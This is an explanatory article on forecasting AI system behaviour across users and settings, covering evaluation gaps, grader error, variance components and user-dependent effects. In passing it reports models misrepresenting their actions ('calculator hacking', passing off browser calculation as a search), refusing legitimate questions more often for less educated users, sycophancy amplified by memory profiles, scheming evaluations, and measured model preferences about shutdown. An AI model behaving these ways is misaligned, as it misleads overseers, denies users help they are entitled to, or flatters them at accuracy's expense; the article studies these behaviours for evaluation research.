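# Predicting how an AI system behaves across users and deployment settings

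## What predicting an AI system's behaviour means

Predicting an AI system's behaviour means estimating how it will respond to people and situations it has not been tested on. Developers test a new system before release, mostly on questions they have written or collected for the purpose, but users then ask for other things in other circumstances. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, uses the term "evaluation gap" for the failure of pre-release tests to reliably predict a system's usefulness or risk after release. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar* (2024) made much the same point and added that test results do not predict what will happen once someone modifies the model.

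People disagree about how to deal with the gap. A few causes may drive most of what a system does, in which case a modest set of tests could identify them and the rest of its behaviour could be predicted from them. Or its behaviour may depend so much on who is asking and for what that the only way to know it is to measure it. Understanding either position requires some background on how these systems work and what exactly one would be predicting.

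### Models, systems and graders

A language model is a program that takes a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Developers build it in two stages. During pre-training, they adjust the numerical weights of a neural network until it predicts an enormous collection of text well. The result, called a base model, continues whatever text it is given, including insults. Post-training makes it more like an assistant. Developers train it further on examples of the outputs they want and use reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others based on human ratings or, in mathematics and programming, on whether the answer is correct.

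When someone uses the finished model, software draws one token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. This is called sampling, and it means that the same question can get different answers. Many recent models also generate a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps, before they answer, so a great many random draws can happen before the reply begins.

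Users rarely interact with a model alone. They use a system, which is a trained model together with its instructions, tools, filters and memory. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as the system around it, which adds a chat interface, web access, content processing and links to other applications. The setting is the context in which the system acts, which includes the product, the task, the instructions, the tools and the conversation so far. Instructions and tools belong to both definitions because the division between system and setting is partly a matter of convenience. For example, someone who compares a tutoring product with a customer-service product built on the same model will usually count everything except the model as part of the setting. Each combination of one kind of user and one setting is called a cell, and a given behaviour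 occurs at some rate in each cell.

Measuring that rate requires deciding which responses count towards it. People can't read a million conversations, so researchers have a second language model, called a grader or judge, apply written criteria to the responses. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites an early result in which strong judges agreed with human preferences over 80% of the time on general chat tasks. The paper also warns that a judge can give the same verdict every time and still disagree with people.

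A grader can also agree with human raters on most answers and still err mostly in one direction. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of legal question answering, a grader matched human raters on 88.3% of answers, wrongly failed 10.8% and wrongly passed 0.9%. As a result, it accepted only 62.1% of the answers, while the human raters accepted 72.0%. Comparisons would still hold if this error were constant, but graders differ from one another and change with each update. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 model judges score school essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The harshest and most lenient judges were 219 points apart, and replacing one version of a judge with another changed its severity by up to 133 points. A developer who updates the grader between the test and the release could easily report a change in behaviour that never happened.

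In the OpenAI study *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) guarded against this by freezing each grader's prompt before release and running the same graders on real conversations afterwards. Strictly speaking, they still forecast the rate at which a particular grader applies a particular label.

### Behaviour as a probability

Because responses are sampled, a system can respond differently to the same input, so its behaviour is better described as a probability distribution. P(r | s, u, c) is the probability of response r given system s, user u and setting c. The rate of a behaviour for a given system, user and setting is the sum of these probabilities over all responses that count as instances of that behaviour. The user affects these probabilities only through what they write and what the system keeps in memory.

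The rate over a whole deployment is the average of the rates in the cells, weighted by each cell's share of the traffic, so it can change even if the system doesn't. For example, a behaviour might occur in 1% of conversations in one cell and 10% in another. If a test draws 95% of its conversations from the first cell and the rest from the second, it will measure an overall rate of 1.45%. If real traffic splits 60 to 40, the overall rate will be 4.6%, about three times as high, even if the test measured the rate in each cell correctly.

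### Rates, rankings and single responses

Predicting an AI system's behaviour can mean estimating how often a behaviour occurs across many conversations, ranking systems or settings from least to most troublesome, or predicting what the system will do in one particular conversation.

Knowing how often an AI system gives a response is not enough to predict reliably whether it will do so in a particular conversation. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) illustrates this with a biased coin. Similarly, suppose an assistant recommends a doctor in 70% of conversations about headaches, and a forecaster knows this figure exactly. Over 10,000 independent conversations, the forecaster expects 7,000 recommendations and will be within about 90 of the true count 95% of the time. For the next conversation, the best guess is that the assistant will recommend a doctor, and this guess is wrong 30%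 of the time. The usual measure of such forecasts is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Lower scores are better. The forecaster scores 0.7 × (0.7 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.7 − 0)² = 0.21, while someone who knew nothing and always said 50% would score 0.25.

Whether the forecaster can do better depends on why the assistant recommends a doctor 70% of the time. If it does so with 70% probability in every conversation, the forecaster cannot expect to score below 0.21. If it always recommends a doctor for severe headaches and never for mild ones, a forecaster who reads the user's message first can get the score down to zero. Statisticians call the first kind of uncertainty aleatoric, meaning irreducible chance, and the second epistemic, meaning that more information would remove it.

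A forecast can also rank behaviours mostly correctly by frequency and still get a rate badly wrong. Williams and colleagues score the direction of a change separately from the closeness of the predicted rate. Across 60 pairs of a behaviour and a release, their predicted and realised rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, so they had the order of common and rare behaviours largely right. Yet for GPT-5.4, "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search, was 21 times as frequent as forecast, at 35.2 cases per 100,000 instead of 1.7. A ranking may be all that a company needs to choose between two systems, but the company can't use it to judge whether either is safe enough.

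One way to predict a system's behaviour is to ask it. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) tested this with a ranking task, asking models in which academic subjects they most often give up a correct answer when the user pushes back. A model's forecasts correlated with its measured behaviour at only 0.20, even when the researchers showed it the exact test questions. The average rate of other models was a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.37. Both correlations are weak, but the comparison suggests that the forecasts drew little on anything particular to the model making them.

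### Six cars with the same average

*Predictable artificial intelligence* (Zhou, Casares and colleagues, 2023; journal version 2026) gives the fullest formal treatment. It focuses on predicting *validity*, V, which is any outcome one cares about, such as whether an answer is correct or safe. It leaves aside predicting every word or action, which is mostly hopeless and often pointless. The probability of validity, p(v | i, s, u), depends on the instance i (one request, or one journey), the system s and the user u. An ordinary test score estimates expected validity, the average of V over all the instances, systems and users in question.

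Unpredictability is a separate quantity. Let F be a family of predictors, for instance all the simple statistical models that use at most two features of the request. Let S be a scoring rule such as the Brier score. Then

unpredictability = the minimum, over all predictors p̂ in F, of the expected value of S(p̂(V | i, s, u), v)

This is the error of the best predictor in the family F. Under this definition, predictability depends on F, and therefore on the features, data and computing power available.

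Their illustration has six imaginary self-driving cars, A to F. Each has an expected validity of 62.5%, so average results don't distinguish them, but they differ in where they fail. Car A's failures depend on how winding the road is, and car B's depend on fog. Predicting the failures of C and D requires both features, while those of E and F fit no simple function of either. The owner of car A can use a map to decide whether to travel, but the owner of car E knows only that slightly more than a third of journeys go wrong.

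E and F may still have a pattern, even though a simple function of fog and bends fails to predict them. The pattern could depend on a feature nobody has recorded, or be too complicated for the family of predictors to capture. Predictability also isn't good in itself, since a car that crashes on every journey is perfectly predictable.

Zhou and colleagues also report cases with real data. In a competition for agents that navigate a simulated environment, a forecaster who knew only each agent's average success got a Brier score of 0.176. Using every recorded feature of the task improved the score to 0.148. Using just three features (the size of the reward, its distance and its position along one axis) improved it to 0.154, nearly four fifths of the gain from using them all. These navigation tasks ended in clear success or failure and are very different from flattery or deception in conversation,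 but they show what a favourable case looks like.

Another case complicates the finding about asking the system. When four GPT-3 models reformatted messy data, their confidence in their own outputs predicted success slightly better than an outside predictor did (for the largest model, a Brier score of 0.096 against 0.125). But getting that confidence requires running the model, so it can't help someone decide whether to run it.

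### The few-mechanism view

On one view most systems resemble cars A to D. A small number of measurable causes predicts most behaviour in cells not yet tested. The argument runs:

1. Different behaviours share causes.
2. These causes hold across users and settings, or change with features that one can measure.
3. A few observations are enough to reveal them.

If all this is true, a developer can test a system in a few combinations of user and deployment setting and forecast its behaviour in the others. One possible shared cause is the persona, the character a model enacts when it answers. According to the persona selection model, this persona is most of what post-training determines.

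*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) is perhaps the cleanest example of the premises in use. Smolin and Wilder asked each model 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three domains: patients who might have kidney disease, players in the deception game Werewolf, and social science experiments with unknown results. Some questions called for a probability, some for a decision, and some for a bet at stated odds. They then assumed that one hidden number, z, drove all the answers about a case, with the log-odds of a "yes" equal to a + b × the log-odds of z. They interpreted z as the model's degree of belief. They inferred z from some of the answers and used it to predict the others.

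For highly capable models, the predictions put pairs of outcomes in the right order 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For the most capable models, accuracy also stayed high when the researchers fitted the relationship on two domains and tested it on the third. Adding a second hidden number did not detectably improve the predictions. Less capable models were much harder to predict.

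The result strongly supports premises 1 and 2, but only within a narrow class of yes-or-no problems. It supports premise 3 less than it first seems to. Smolin and Wilder infer z separately for each patient or game, from the model's other answers about that patient or game, so a new case still requires some measurement. The result also doesn't show that two quite different behaviours, such as flattery and deception, have a common source, because the 16 answers governed by one number are all about one fact.

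Apollo Research's *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* counts against premise 3 more directly. Scheming is the covert pursuit of goals that the people in charge of a system would not accept. In May 2024 the organisation designed tests for what it took to be necessary components of scheming, such as a model's ability to reason about itself while carrying out a task. These tests poorly predicted the results of the tests of scheming proper that it published in December. Apollo Research presents this as an informal note, less rigorous than a paper, and different components might have predicted scheming better. But anyone who relies on a few observations has to choose them in advance, and even people who had thought hard about the problem chose ones that did not predict well.

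### The case-by-case view

The opposing view is that too much of a system's behaviour is specific to the cell, so that one must measure it there. Its premises are:

1. Interactions are large. An interaction is the part of a difference that appears only for a particular combination, such as one kind of user in one setting.
2. Interactions do not reduce to features that one can measure beforehand.
3. The harms that matter can lie in untested cells.

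Premise 1 requires an interaction, meaning that shifts in a model's behaviour between settings must differ from one user to the next. Its defenders can cite work such as *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), on how a model's preferences change with the deployment context, but a shift between settings is not enough to support the premise. If the shift is the same for every kind of user, one measurement per setting will capture it. How much the shifts differ between users is a question about components of variance.

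Premise 2 has the same weakness as the case of cars E and F, because even if every known feature fails, an unknown one might work. This may not matter much in practice, since a developer with a release date can use only the features already identified. In *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, Alan Chan of the research organisation GovAI gives the premise some support, noting that an understanding of how test results carry over in one use case may not apply to another.

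Premise 3 is the easiest to defend. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) describes a model whose test set contains almost no toxic language, while some real users write mostly in toxic language. The tests therefore leave the model's behaviour towards those users nearly unexamined. Tests can also miss failures because they are rare. A catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of 1 million, so, as Williams and colleagues point out, the simulation will probably miss it.

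That last example also counts against the case-by-case view, or at least against the hope that measurement will be enough. A developer who tests the right combination of user, task and tools can still miss a rare harm, and there are too many combinations to test them all. Fifty kinds of user, 200 tasks and ten sets of tools make 100,000 combinations, and 1,000 conversations in each would come to 100 million. Chan thinks real conditions vary too much for exhaustive testing. He hopes a scientific understanding of generalisation will let developers predict behaviour in conditions they haven't tested, which is roughly what people who hold the few-mechanism view expect. If no such understanding is possible, developers will learn much of what a system does only after its release.

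Both views are matters of degree, and they may hold for different behaviours of the same system. Calculator hacking can occur only where the system has a browser, while a general habit of giving way to the user might appear nearly everywhere, at rates that can be predicted from one or two measurements. Each behaviour therefore needs its own test of how much of the difference between held-out cells (those not used to make the forecast) a few measured features can explain. How much unexplained difference is tolerable depends on the decision. A forecast within a factor of three may be good enough for choosing between two sets of instructions, but useless for a harm whose rate must stay below one in a million.

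## Heterogeneity: noise, steady differences and interactions

Heterogeneity means differences between users or settings beyond chance variation. Its presence alone doesn't decide between the few-mechanism view and the case-by-case view. If a system refuses experts 10 percentage points more often than novices in every product, a developer needs to measure that gap only once. The choice between the views depends on whether the gap changes from one setting to the next and, if it does, whether anything known in advance predicts the change.

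Statisticians separate these possibilities by writing the measured rate of a behaviour in a cell as a sum:

rate in a cell = average + user effect + setting effect + user-by-setting interaction + noise

The average is taken over all the cells. The user effect is the difference between one kind of user's average rate across all settings and that overall average, and the setting effect is the same difference for one setting across all users. The interaction is the part of a cell's true rate that these three terms leave unexplained. Noise is the difference between the true rate and the rate in the conversations collected.

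### Two systems with three rates in common

Suppose two imaginary systems, A and B, each serve novices and experts, either in a chat window or through an agent, which carries out a task in many steps using tools. They refuse requests at these rates:

| | Novice, chat | Expert, chat | Novice, agent | Expert, agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| System B | 10% | 20% | 30% | 10% |

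In chat, the refusal rate is 10 percentage points higher for experts than for novices. A forecaster who knows only the first three rates would add this gap to the novices' rate with an agent. The resulting forecast, 30 + (20 − 10) = 40%, is correct for System A and 30 points too high for System B.

Splitting the variance of the four rates (their average squared distance from the mean) shows where the difference comes from. System A's mean rate is 25%. Novices average 20% and experts 30%, so the user effects are −5 and +5 points and contribute 5² = 25 to the variance. Chat averages 15% and the agent 35%, so the setting effects are −10 and +10 points and contribute 10² = 100. Together with the mean, these effects reproduce every rate exactly, so the interaction contributes nothing. The total variance is 125, with 20% due to the user and 80% to the setting.

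System B has a mean rate of 17.5%. Novices average 20% and experts 15%, while chat averages 15% and the agent 20%. Each of these averages is 2.5 points from the mean, so user and setting each contribute 2.5² = 6.25 to the variance. For experts with an agent, adding the two effects to the mean gives 17.5 − 2.5 + 2.5 = 17.5%, which is 7.5 points above the actual rate of 10%. The same calculation is also off by 7.5 points in the other three cells, so the interaction contributes 7.5² = 56.25. Of the total variance of 68.75, the user accounts for about 9%, the setting for about 9% and the interaction for about 82%.

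System B's rates vary less than System A's, but they are much harder to predict. If there are no interactions, so that the effects of users, tasks and tools add up, 258 well-chosen measurements determine the rates in all 100,000 combinations from the earlier example (one starting point, plus 49 differences for kinds of user, 199 for tasks and 9 for sets of tools).

In practice, the first three rates are only estimates. With 100 conversations in each cell, System A's measured fourth rate could easily differ from the forecast by 16 points through chance alone. With 1,000 in each, that margin falls to about 5 points. More data reduces the noise, but the 30-point miss for System B would remain even with a billion conversations from each of the first three cells.

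An interaction can also come from the choice of units. In chat, the odds that System A refuses an expert are 2.25 times the odds that it refuses a novice. Someone who carried over this ratio instead of the 10-point gap would forecast a 49% refusal rate for experts with an agent, and would conclude that System A has an interaction. System B refuses experts more often than novices in chat but less often with an agent, so no change of units that preserves the order of the rates can remove its interaction.

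### Generalizability theory

Real tables have far more cells, and every rate in them is noisy, so researchers have to estimate the shares. The standard method is generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972. It treats each score as one draw from all the measurements someone could have made. An exam mark, for instance, depends on the student (the object of measurement) and on the questions and the examiner (the facets). The method divides the variance of the marks among them.

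*Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) lists the components of score variance when people write on several tasks and several raters mark their work. There are three main effects (person, task and rater), three two-way interactions, and one three-way interaction that also contains the leftover noise. Separating the three-way interaction from the noise requires repeated runs, because with a single run for each combination, either one appears as an odd score. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), a study of benchmarks that language models grade, ran everything three times for this reason.

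Once researchers have the components, they can work out what more data would buy. In a simplified version of the formula that Messing (2026) uses in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, a model answers N questions in W wordings, R times each, and the error variance of its average score is

question variance / N + wording variance / W + question-by-wording variance / (N × W) + noise / (N × W × R)

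Repeating the runs reduces only the last term, and adding questions does not reduce the wording term. *Ask Which, Not How Good* makes the same point about graders. If they disagree about which system is better, only adding more graders will help, no matter how many questions there are.

### Prompt wording, questions and repeated runs

Several 2026 studies have applied this kind of analysis to language models. Most of them use models in place of the users in the example above, so the interactions show whether a change of prompt affects every model in the same way.

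Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, with ten prompts and 100 runs of each. They counted the ideas and scored their originality automatically. For originality, the model accounted for 41% of the variance, the prompt for 36%, the interaction between them for 12% and repeated runs for 11%. For the number of ideas, the model accounted for 51%, the prompt for 4% and repeated runs for 34%, which leaves about 11% for the interaction. The shares therefore depended on which feature of the answers was measured. The prompt's 36% share for originality also reflects differences in instructions as well as wording, since some prompts told the model to do something extra, such as act as a highly creative person, while others only rephrased the request or added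 spelling errors.

Messing's analysis of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, comes closer to isolating wording. He gave several models the same questions in four wordings that were meant to be equivalent, and repeated the runs. Differences between questions made up about 80% of the error variance in average accuracy. Another 10.5% came from the interaction between question and model, because different questions are hard for different models. All the terms involving wording together made up 2.7%, and accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across the four wordings.

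Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) found in *Brittlebench* that changes that preserve a question's meaning, such as typos, extra punctuation or paraphrases, could account for up to half of the variance in a given model's performance. This seems to contradict Messing's result, but Messing's shares describe an average over many questions, while the *Brittlebench* figure describes single answers. If a new wording turns five right answers wrong and five wrong answers right, ten answers change but the average stays the same. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues also made rougher changes than Messing did, and they ran each version only once, so their figure includes any noise from sampling. They acknowledge that it is an upper bound.

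Their results for eight models also show a milder version of the contrast between Systems A and B in real models. For each model, they recorded the largest loss of accuracy from any change of a given type, averaged over six tests. The losses from typos and other word-level changes averaged 8.1 points and ranged only from 6.5 to 9.4. Padding the prompt with stray characters lowered accuracy by a similar 8.8 points on average, but the losses ranged from 0.8 points for GPT-5 to 21.6 for Llama 3.1 8B. Forecasting each model's loss from the average of the other seven would give errors of at most 1.9 points for word-level changes, but up to 14.6 for padding. Word-level changes therefore have close to a steady effect, while padding combines a steady effect with a substantial interaction.

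*How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (Hung, 2026) reports the largest interaction in this group of studies. Hung presented 15 outcomes, including shutdown and the loss of memory between conversations, to eight models in five prompt formats, five times each. One format asked the model to choose between two outcomes, another asked for an exchange rate between them, and two others tested when the model would stop collecting points because of an attached penalty. He found that 12.4% of what distinguishes one model's ranking of the outcomes from another's would survive a change of format. The other 87.6% came from the three-way interaction of model, format and outcome, far above the 36.5% that his method would rarely exceed on simulated data with no effect of format. He estimates that a reliable ranking would take about 38 formats.

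The result is striking, but the evidence for it is fairly weak. It comes from a short research sprint by one independent researcher, and three of the eight models gave too few usable answers for the main analysis. The formats may also measure different things, since a model can consistently prefer one outcome to another without having a stable exchange rate between them. Still, preferences measured in one format would have been poor predictors of the answers in another.

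These shares depend on which prompts and models are included, so adding a very unusual prompt or dropping a weak model changes them. A large share of a tiny variance may not matter in practice. Haase, Messing and Hung also didn't include different kinds of user, so their figures don't estimate the user-by-setting interaction.

### The same dispute about people

Psychologists spent decades on a similar question. Studies from the 1920s onward found only weak correlations between how people ranked on a trait in one situation and how they ranked in another. In *Personality and Assessment* (1968), Walter Mischel challenged the traditional view that people have stable traits, such as conscientiousness, that are evident in most situations. He argued for attention to the situation as the person perceives it.

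Defenders of traits replied that one should average behaviour over many situations. The Spearman-Brown formula shows why this works. If the correlation between two situations is r, the correlation between averages over two sets of k situations is kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). With r = 0.2 and k = 25, this gives 0.86. People can therefore differ reliably on average even though their behaviour in one situation is a poor guide to their behaviour in another. Averaging helps show which of two people is generally more aggressive, but it discards information about the situations in which each is aggressive.

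*Personas Are Not People* (Harry and Feng, 2026) cites an analysis of Reddit users in which 72% to 74% of the variance in traits lay within persons. Only part of that variance comes from interactions between the person and the situation. The rest is noise and responses that everyone shares, such as being quieter at a funeral than at a party. The figure is therefore weaker support for measuring people situation by situation than it seems.

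*A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality* (Mischel and Shoda, 1995) describes a study that isolated this remainder. Observers at a summer camp followed children aged 7 to 13 for six weeks, averaging 167 hours per child, and recorded their behaviour in five situations: when another child teased them or approached them in a friendly way, and when an adult praised them, warned them or gave them a time-out. The researchers compared each child with the other children in the same situation, which removed the setting effect. They then correlated each child's pattern across the five situations in one set of observations with that child's pattern in another set. Correlation ignores the child's overall level, so this removed the user effect too. If only noise had remained, the correlations would have averaged zero.

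The correlations averaged 0.47 for verbal aggression, 0.41 for compliance, 0.28 for whining and 0.19 for friendly, helpful talk. One child was unusually aggressive when an adult warned him but not when a peer approached him, and a second child showed the reverse. Mischel and Shoda call such patterns "if … then" profiles and treat them as part of personality. The correlations are modest, and the pattern for helpful talk was barely stable, but they show that at least some of what psychologists had averaged away as error was a repeatable interaction.

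How the situations were described mattered. Earlier researchers had mostly defined them by place or activity, such as the dining hall or a woodworking class. Knowing that a child is aggressive in woodworking class doesn't help much in predicting his behavior elsewhere. If he is aggressive when adults warn him, researchers can make a prediction for any place where adults warn children, including places nobody has observed.

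Cronbach, who gave psychology a way to estimate interactions, also called in 1957 for research into how people's aptitudes interact with the treatments they receive. That research was flourishing by the time he wrote *Beyond the Two Disciplines of Scientific Psychology* (1975), but he had come to worry that generalisations decay over time.

In *Behavioural science is unlikely to change the world without a heterogeneity revolution*, Bryan, Tipton and Yeager (2021) renewed the call to study how effects vary between groups. Their main example is Opower, a company that told households how their energy use compared with their neighbours'. In 17 experiments with about 600,000 households, the comparisons cut energy use by an average of 2%. When the programme reached another 8 million households, the average effect was much smaller. The first communities were richer and more concerned about the environment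 than the later ones, so Bryan and colleagues see no reason to think the early result was a fluke.

They also think the difference gives clues about how the programme works. The comparison may remind people of values they already hold, or it may motivate only easy savings, such as heating a swimming pool less. Researchers can test such ideas by removing the condition the effect supposedly depends on, which Bryan and colleagues call a "switch", and checking whether the effect weakens.

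Researchers may explain away every failure by finding a group for which the intervention worked. *Individual Responses versus Aggregate Group-Level Results* reviews growth mindset interventions, which teach students that intelligence can grow, and describes a shift from claims of large overall gains to claims about selected groups and circumstances. If an intervention does nothing and researchers test it in 20 unrelated groups at the usual 5% threshold, they have a 64% chance of at least one false success. An explanation based on group differences therefore has to predict results in groups that the researchers didn't use to find it.

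### Lawful interactions

An interaction is lawful if a rule predicts it in new cells. The rule may use features of the users and settings that can be measured beforehand, or a few hidden dimensions estimated from other cells. Even large interactions support the few-mechanism view if they are lawful. The case-by-case view holds only if there are interactions that no available rule predicts.

System B's interaction may or may not be reducible. Suppose that experts who set up an agent usually include written authorisation for the task, and that this lowers the refusal rate by 30 points. The forecast for experts with an agent is then 40 − 30 = 10%, which matches the observed rate. Many other explanations would fit four cells equally well, but the developer can test this one by removing the authorisation. The refusal rate should then rise to 40%, and if it stays at 10%, the explanation is wrong.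 If every such explanation fails, the interaction is irreducible for the developer's purposes.

Gringras ran a test of this kind on real models in *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026). A scaffold is the software around a model that organises its work. One of the scaffolds tested, map-reduce, has the model split a question into parts, answer each part separately and combine the results. On questions that tempt a model to agree with the user's opinion, map-reduce changed the average rate of independent answers by only 0.4 points, even though the rate fell by 16.8 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and rose by 18.8 points for Llama 4.

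Gringras noticed that map-reduce usually removed the multiple-choice options before the model worked on the parts. He therefore put the options back and tested five models on 200 questions about social bias and common misconceptions. These are the losses in percentage points, compared with asking each model directly:

| Model | Loss under map-reduce | Loss with the options restored |
|---|---|---|
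| DeepSeek V3.2 | 30.5 | 10.5 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 17.5 | 6.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16.0 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 15.0 | 9.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 7.5 | 7.5 |

Restoring the options reduced the losses in four models and made them more similar. The gap between the most and least affected model fell from 23 points to 9. Much of the scaffold's seemingly model-specific effect therefore seems to have had one cause, the missing options, which a developer could have found by reading the prompts the scaffold sent.

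The evidence isn't clean, because the restored version also told the model to consider the options, so restoring them wasn't the only change. With 200 questions, the change for each model is uncertain by about 6 points either way. Gringras didn't repeat the test on the questions about agreeing with the user, where Opus and Llama 4 had moved in opposite directions. Llama 4 gave 143 acceptable answers out of 200 with or without the options, so even a developer who fully understood the missing options would have had to test Llama 4 to learn that restoring them didn't change its score.

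## Differences between users

The same system can respond differently to two people because of what they say about themselves, what their names or dialects suggest, what it has stored about them, or how hard they press for a particular answer. Studies of each feature give some idea of how much of the difference a few of them can account for.

### Different users and different requests

Usage logs alone can't show how a system treats different people, because people ask for different things. Suppose a system refuses 2% of cooking questions and 20% of medical questions, no matter who asks. If 10% of a group's questions are medical and the rest are about cooking, the system refuses 3.8% of them. If another group's questions are 40% medical, it refuses 9.2%, more than twice the rate, even though it treats both groups the same way.

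Most researchers keep the request fixed and change only the information about the user. This isolates the system's reaction to the user, but it leaves out the effects of people's different needs and ways of writing. A developer launching a product in a new country has to forecast both effects, because the refusal rate there will depend on what people ask as well as on how the system treats them.

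### What users say about themselves

Yildirim (2026), in *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents*, tested the effect of a single sentence of personal information. The test used AgentHarm, a set of 176 multi-step tasks with harmful and harmless versions. Each model attempted every task with no information about the user, with a short bio of a project coordinator who likes reading and films, and with the same bio followed by "I have a mental health condition." The tasks, tools and scoring stayed the same. These are average scores on the harmless tasks, where 100% would mean that the model fully met the grader's criteria every time:

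| Model | No bio | Bio | Bio and disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 59.5% | 50.7% | 44.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 62.3% | 55.7% | 51.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 64.2% | 54.6% | 51.4% |

In all three models, more than half of the loss came from the bland bio. For Opus 4.5, the gap between people who had disclosed a condition and people about whom the system knew nothing was 14.9 points, but the disclosure accounts for only 6.1 of them. The other 8.8 points might be lost for anyone with a bio, so they are more an effect of the setting than a difference between users.

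The size of the effect also varied by model, and GPT-5 mini stayed near 75% throughout. The models also tended to complete fewer harmful tasks when given a bio, which suggests they became more cautious in general. The effects of the disclosure were modest, and not all of them remained statistically significant after Yildirim corrected for the number of comparisons.

In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) put short user bios before 1,817 multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions. Claude 3 Opus declined to answer almost 11% of the time when the bio described a user who had little education and wasn't a native English speaker, compared with 3.6% when there was no bio. GPT-4 and Llama 3 8B showed no such increase. But all three models answered the questions about misconceptions less accurately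 for less educated users. A language model wrote most of the bios, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that such bios tend towards caricature and may exaggerate the gaps.

More recent studies of people seeking emotional support have found little difference in refusals. *CompAIssionate Other* (2026) compared six models' responses to posts about suicidal thoughts. In all but one case, refusal rates differed by at most 2% between writers who disclosed a marginalised identity and writers who disclosed a majority one. *How Does LGBTQIA+ Identity Affect LLM Behavior?* (2026) reports no refusals in 450 responses, 150 each for users who said they were straight, users who said they were LGBTQIA+ and users who disclosed nothing. Samples of that size could have missed a true refusal rate of up to about 2% in each group.

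Some of the 450 responses made assumptions about the user, such as assumptions about how gay men cope with difficulties. A developer who counted only refusals would have missed them. The results also do not show that newer models have closed the gap seen in Claude 3 Opus, because a request for support is very different from a science question.

### Names, dialects and languages

A user's name can also suggest their gender or race, even if they never state it. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), a paper from OpenAI, studied how names affect the responses of ChatGPT, which had access to the user's name in about 15% of chats. The researchers generated responses from six models to 1.1 million real prompts, changing only the user's name. They compared typically female names with typically male ones, and also compared names associated with four racial groups.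 GPT-4o then judged whether each pair of responses reflected a harmful stereotype, without being told which response went with which name. Since responses also differ by chance, the researchers subtracted the rate at which pairs went against the stereotype from the rate at which they matched it.

For gender, the resulting rate was below 0.1% over a random sample of chats. It was above 2% when GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote stories, while the other models stayed below 1% on all 66 tasks. Response quality did not differ significantly. The gender results are the most reliable, because GPT-4o's ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.86 for gender but only 0.34 for comparisons between Hispanic and white names. Before reinforcement learning, the models' biases were roughly 3 to 12 times as large, so later training seems to have removed most of the effect. OpenAI still includes a first-person fairness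 evaluation in its documentation for GPT-5.6.

Changing only the name in a prompt can't show whether a model reacts to how people write. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, found that language models were prejudiced against speakers of African American English. According to the summary in *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), the models expressed fairly positive stereotypes of African Americans when the text mentioned race, but made negative judgements when only the dialect implied it. This contrast was especially strong in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which had been trained with human feedback. That training may have taught them to avoid offensive statements about race without changing how they react to dialect.

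Language models still show dialect prejudice. In *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026), ten models associated text in African American English and Nigerian Pidgin with more negative housing-related adjectives than text with the same meaning in Standard American English. The stereotypes differed between the two dialects. Word associations are weaker evidence than decisions about real tenants would be, but these appeared in models from several developers. One possible cause is a shortage of training examples. *Dialect vs Demographics* cites estimates that African American English makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in major training collections.

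The user's language can matter much less than the model. *RealityTest* (2026) measured how often models disclose that they are an AI when asked directly. Language accounted for only 1% to 3% of the variance, while the disclosure rate was 13% for GPT-4o and 86% for GPT-5.1.

### Memory and personalisation

Many assistants now keep a profile of the user or draw on earlier conversations. Research on how this changes their behaviour has focused on sycophancy, or agreeing with the user even when this makes the answer less accurate.

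Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of real conversations between 38 students at American colleges and a chatbot built on GPT-4.1 Mini. The students sent an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then gave five models ten Reddit posts about personal conflicts in which readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. The models received each post with no context, with a student's conversations, or with a memory profile extracted from those conversations. A response counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the writer had done anything wrong.

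With no context, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave sycophantic responses 30% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4 36% and GPT-4.1 Mini 73%. Memory profiles raised these rates by an estimated 45, 33 and 16 percentage points. The full conversations raised them by only 12, 2 and 4 points, even though all the information in the profiles was also in the conversations. This may be partly because the profiles came with an instruction to personalise the response. Llama 4 Scout's rate rose by 25 points with the conversations but didn't change significantly with the profiles. GPT-5.1's rate didn't change significantly with either.

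The students' gender and politics made no significant difference, but a study of 38 people could miss a sizeable one.

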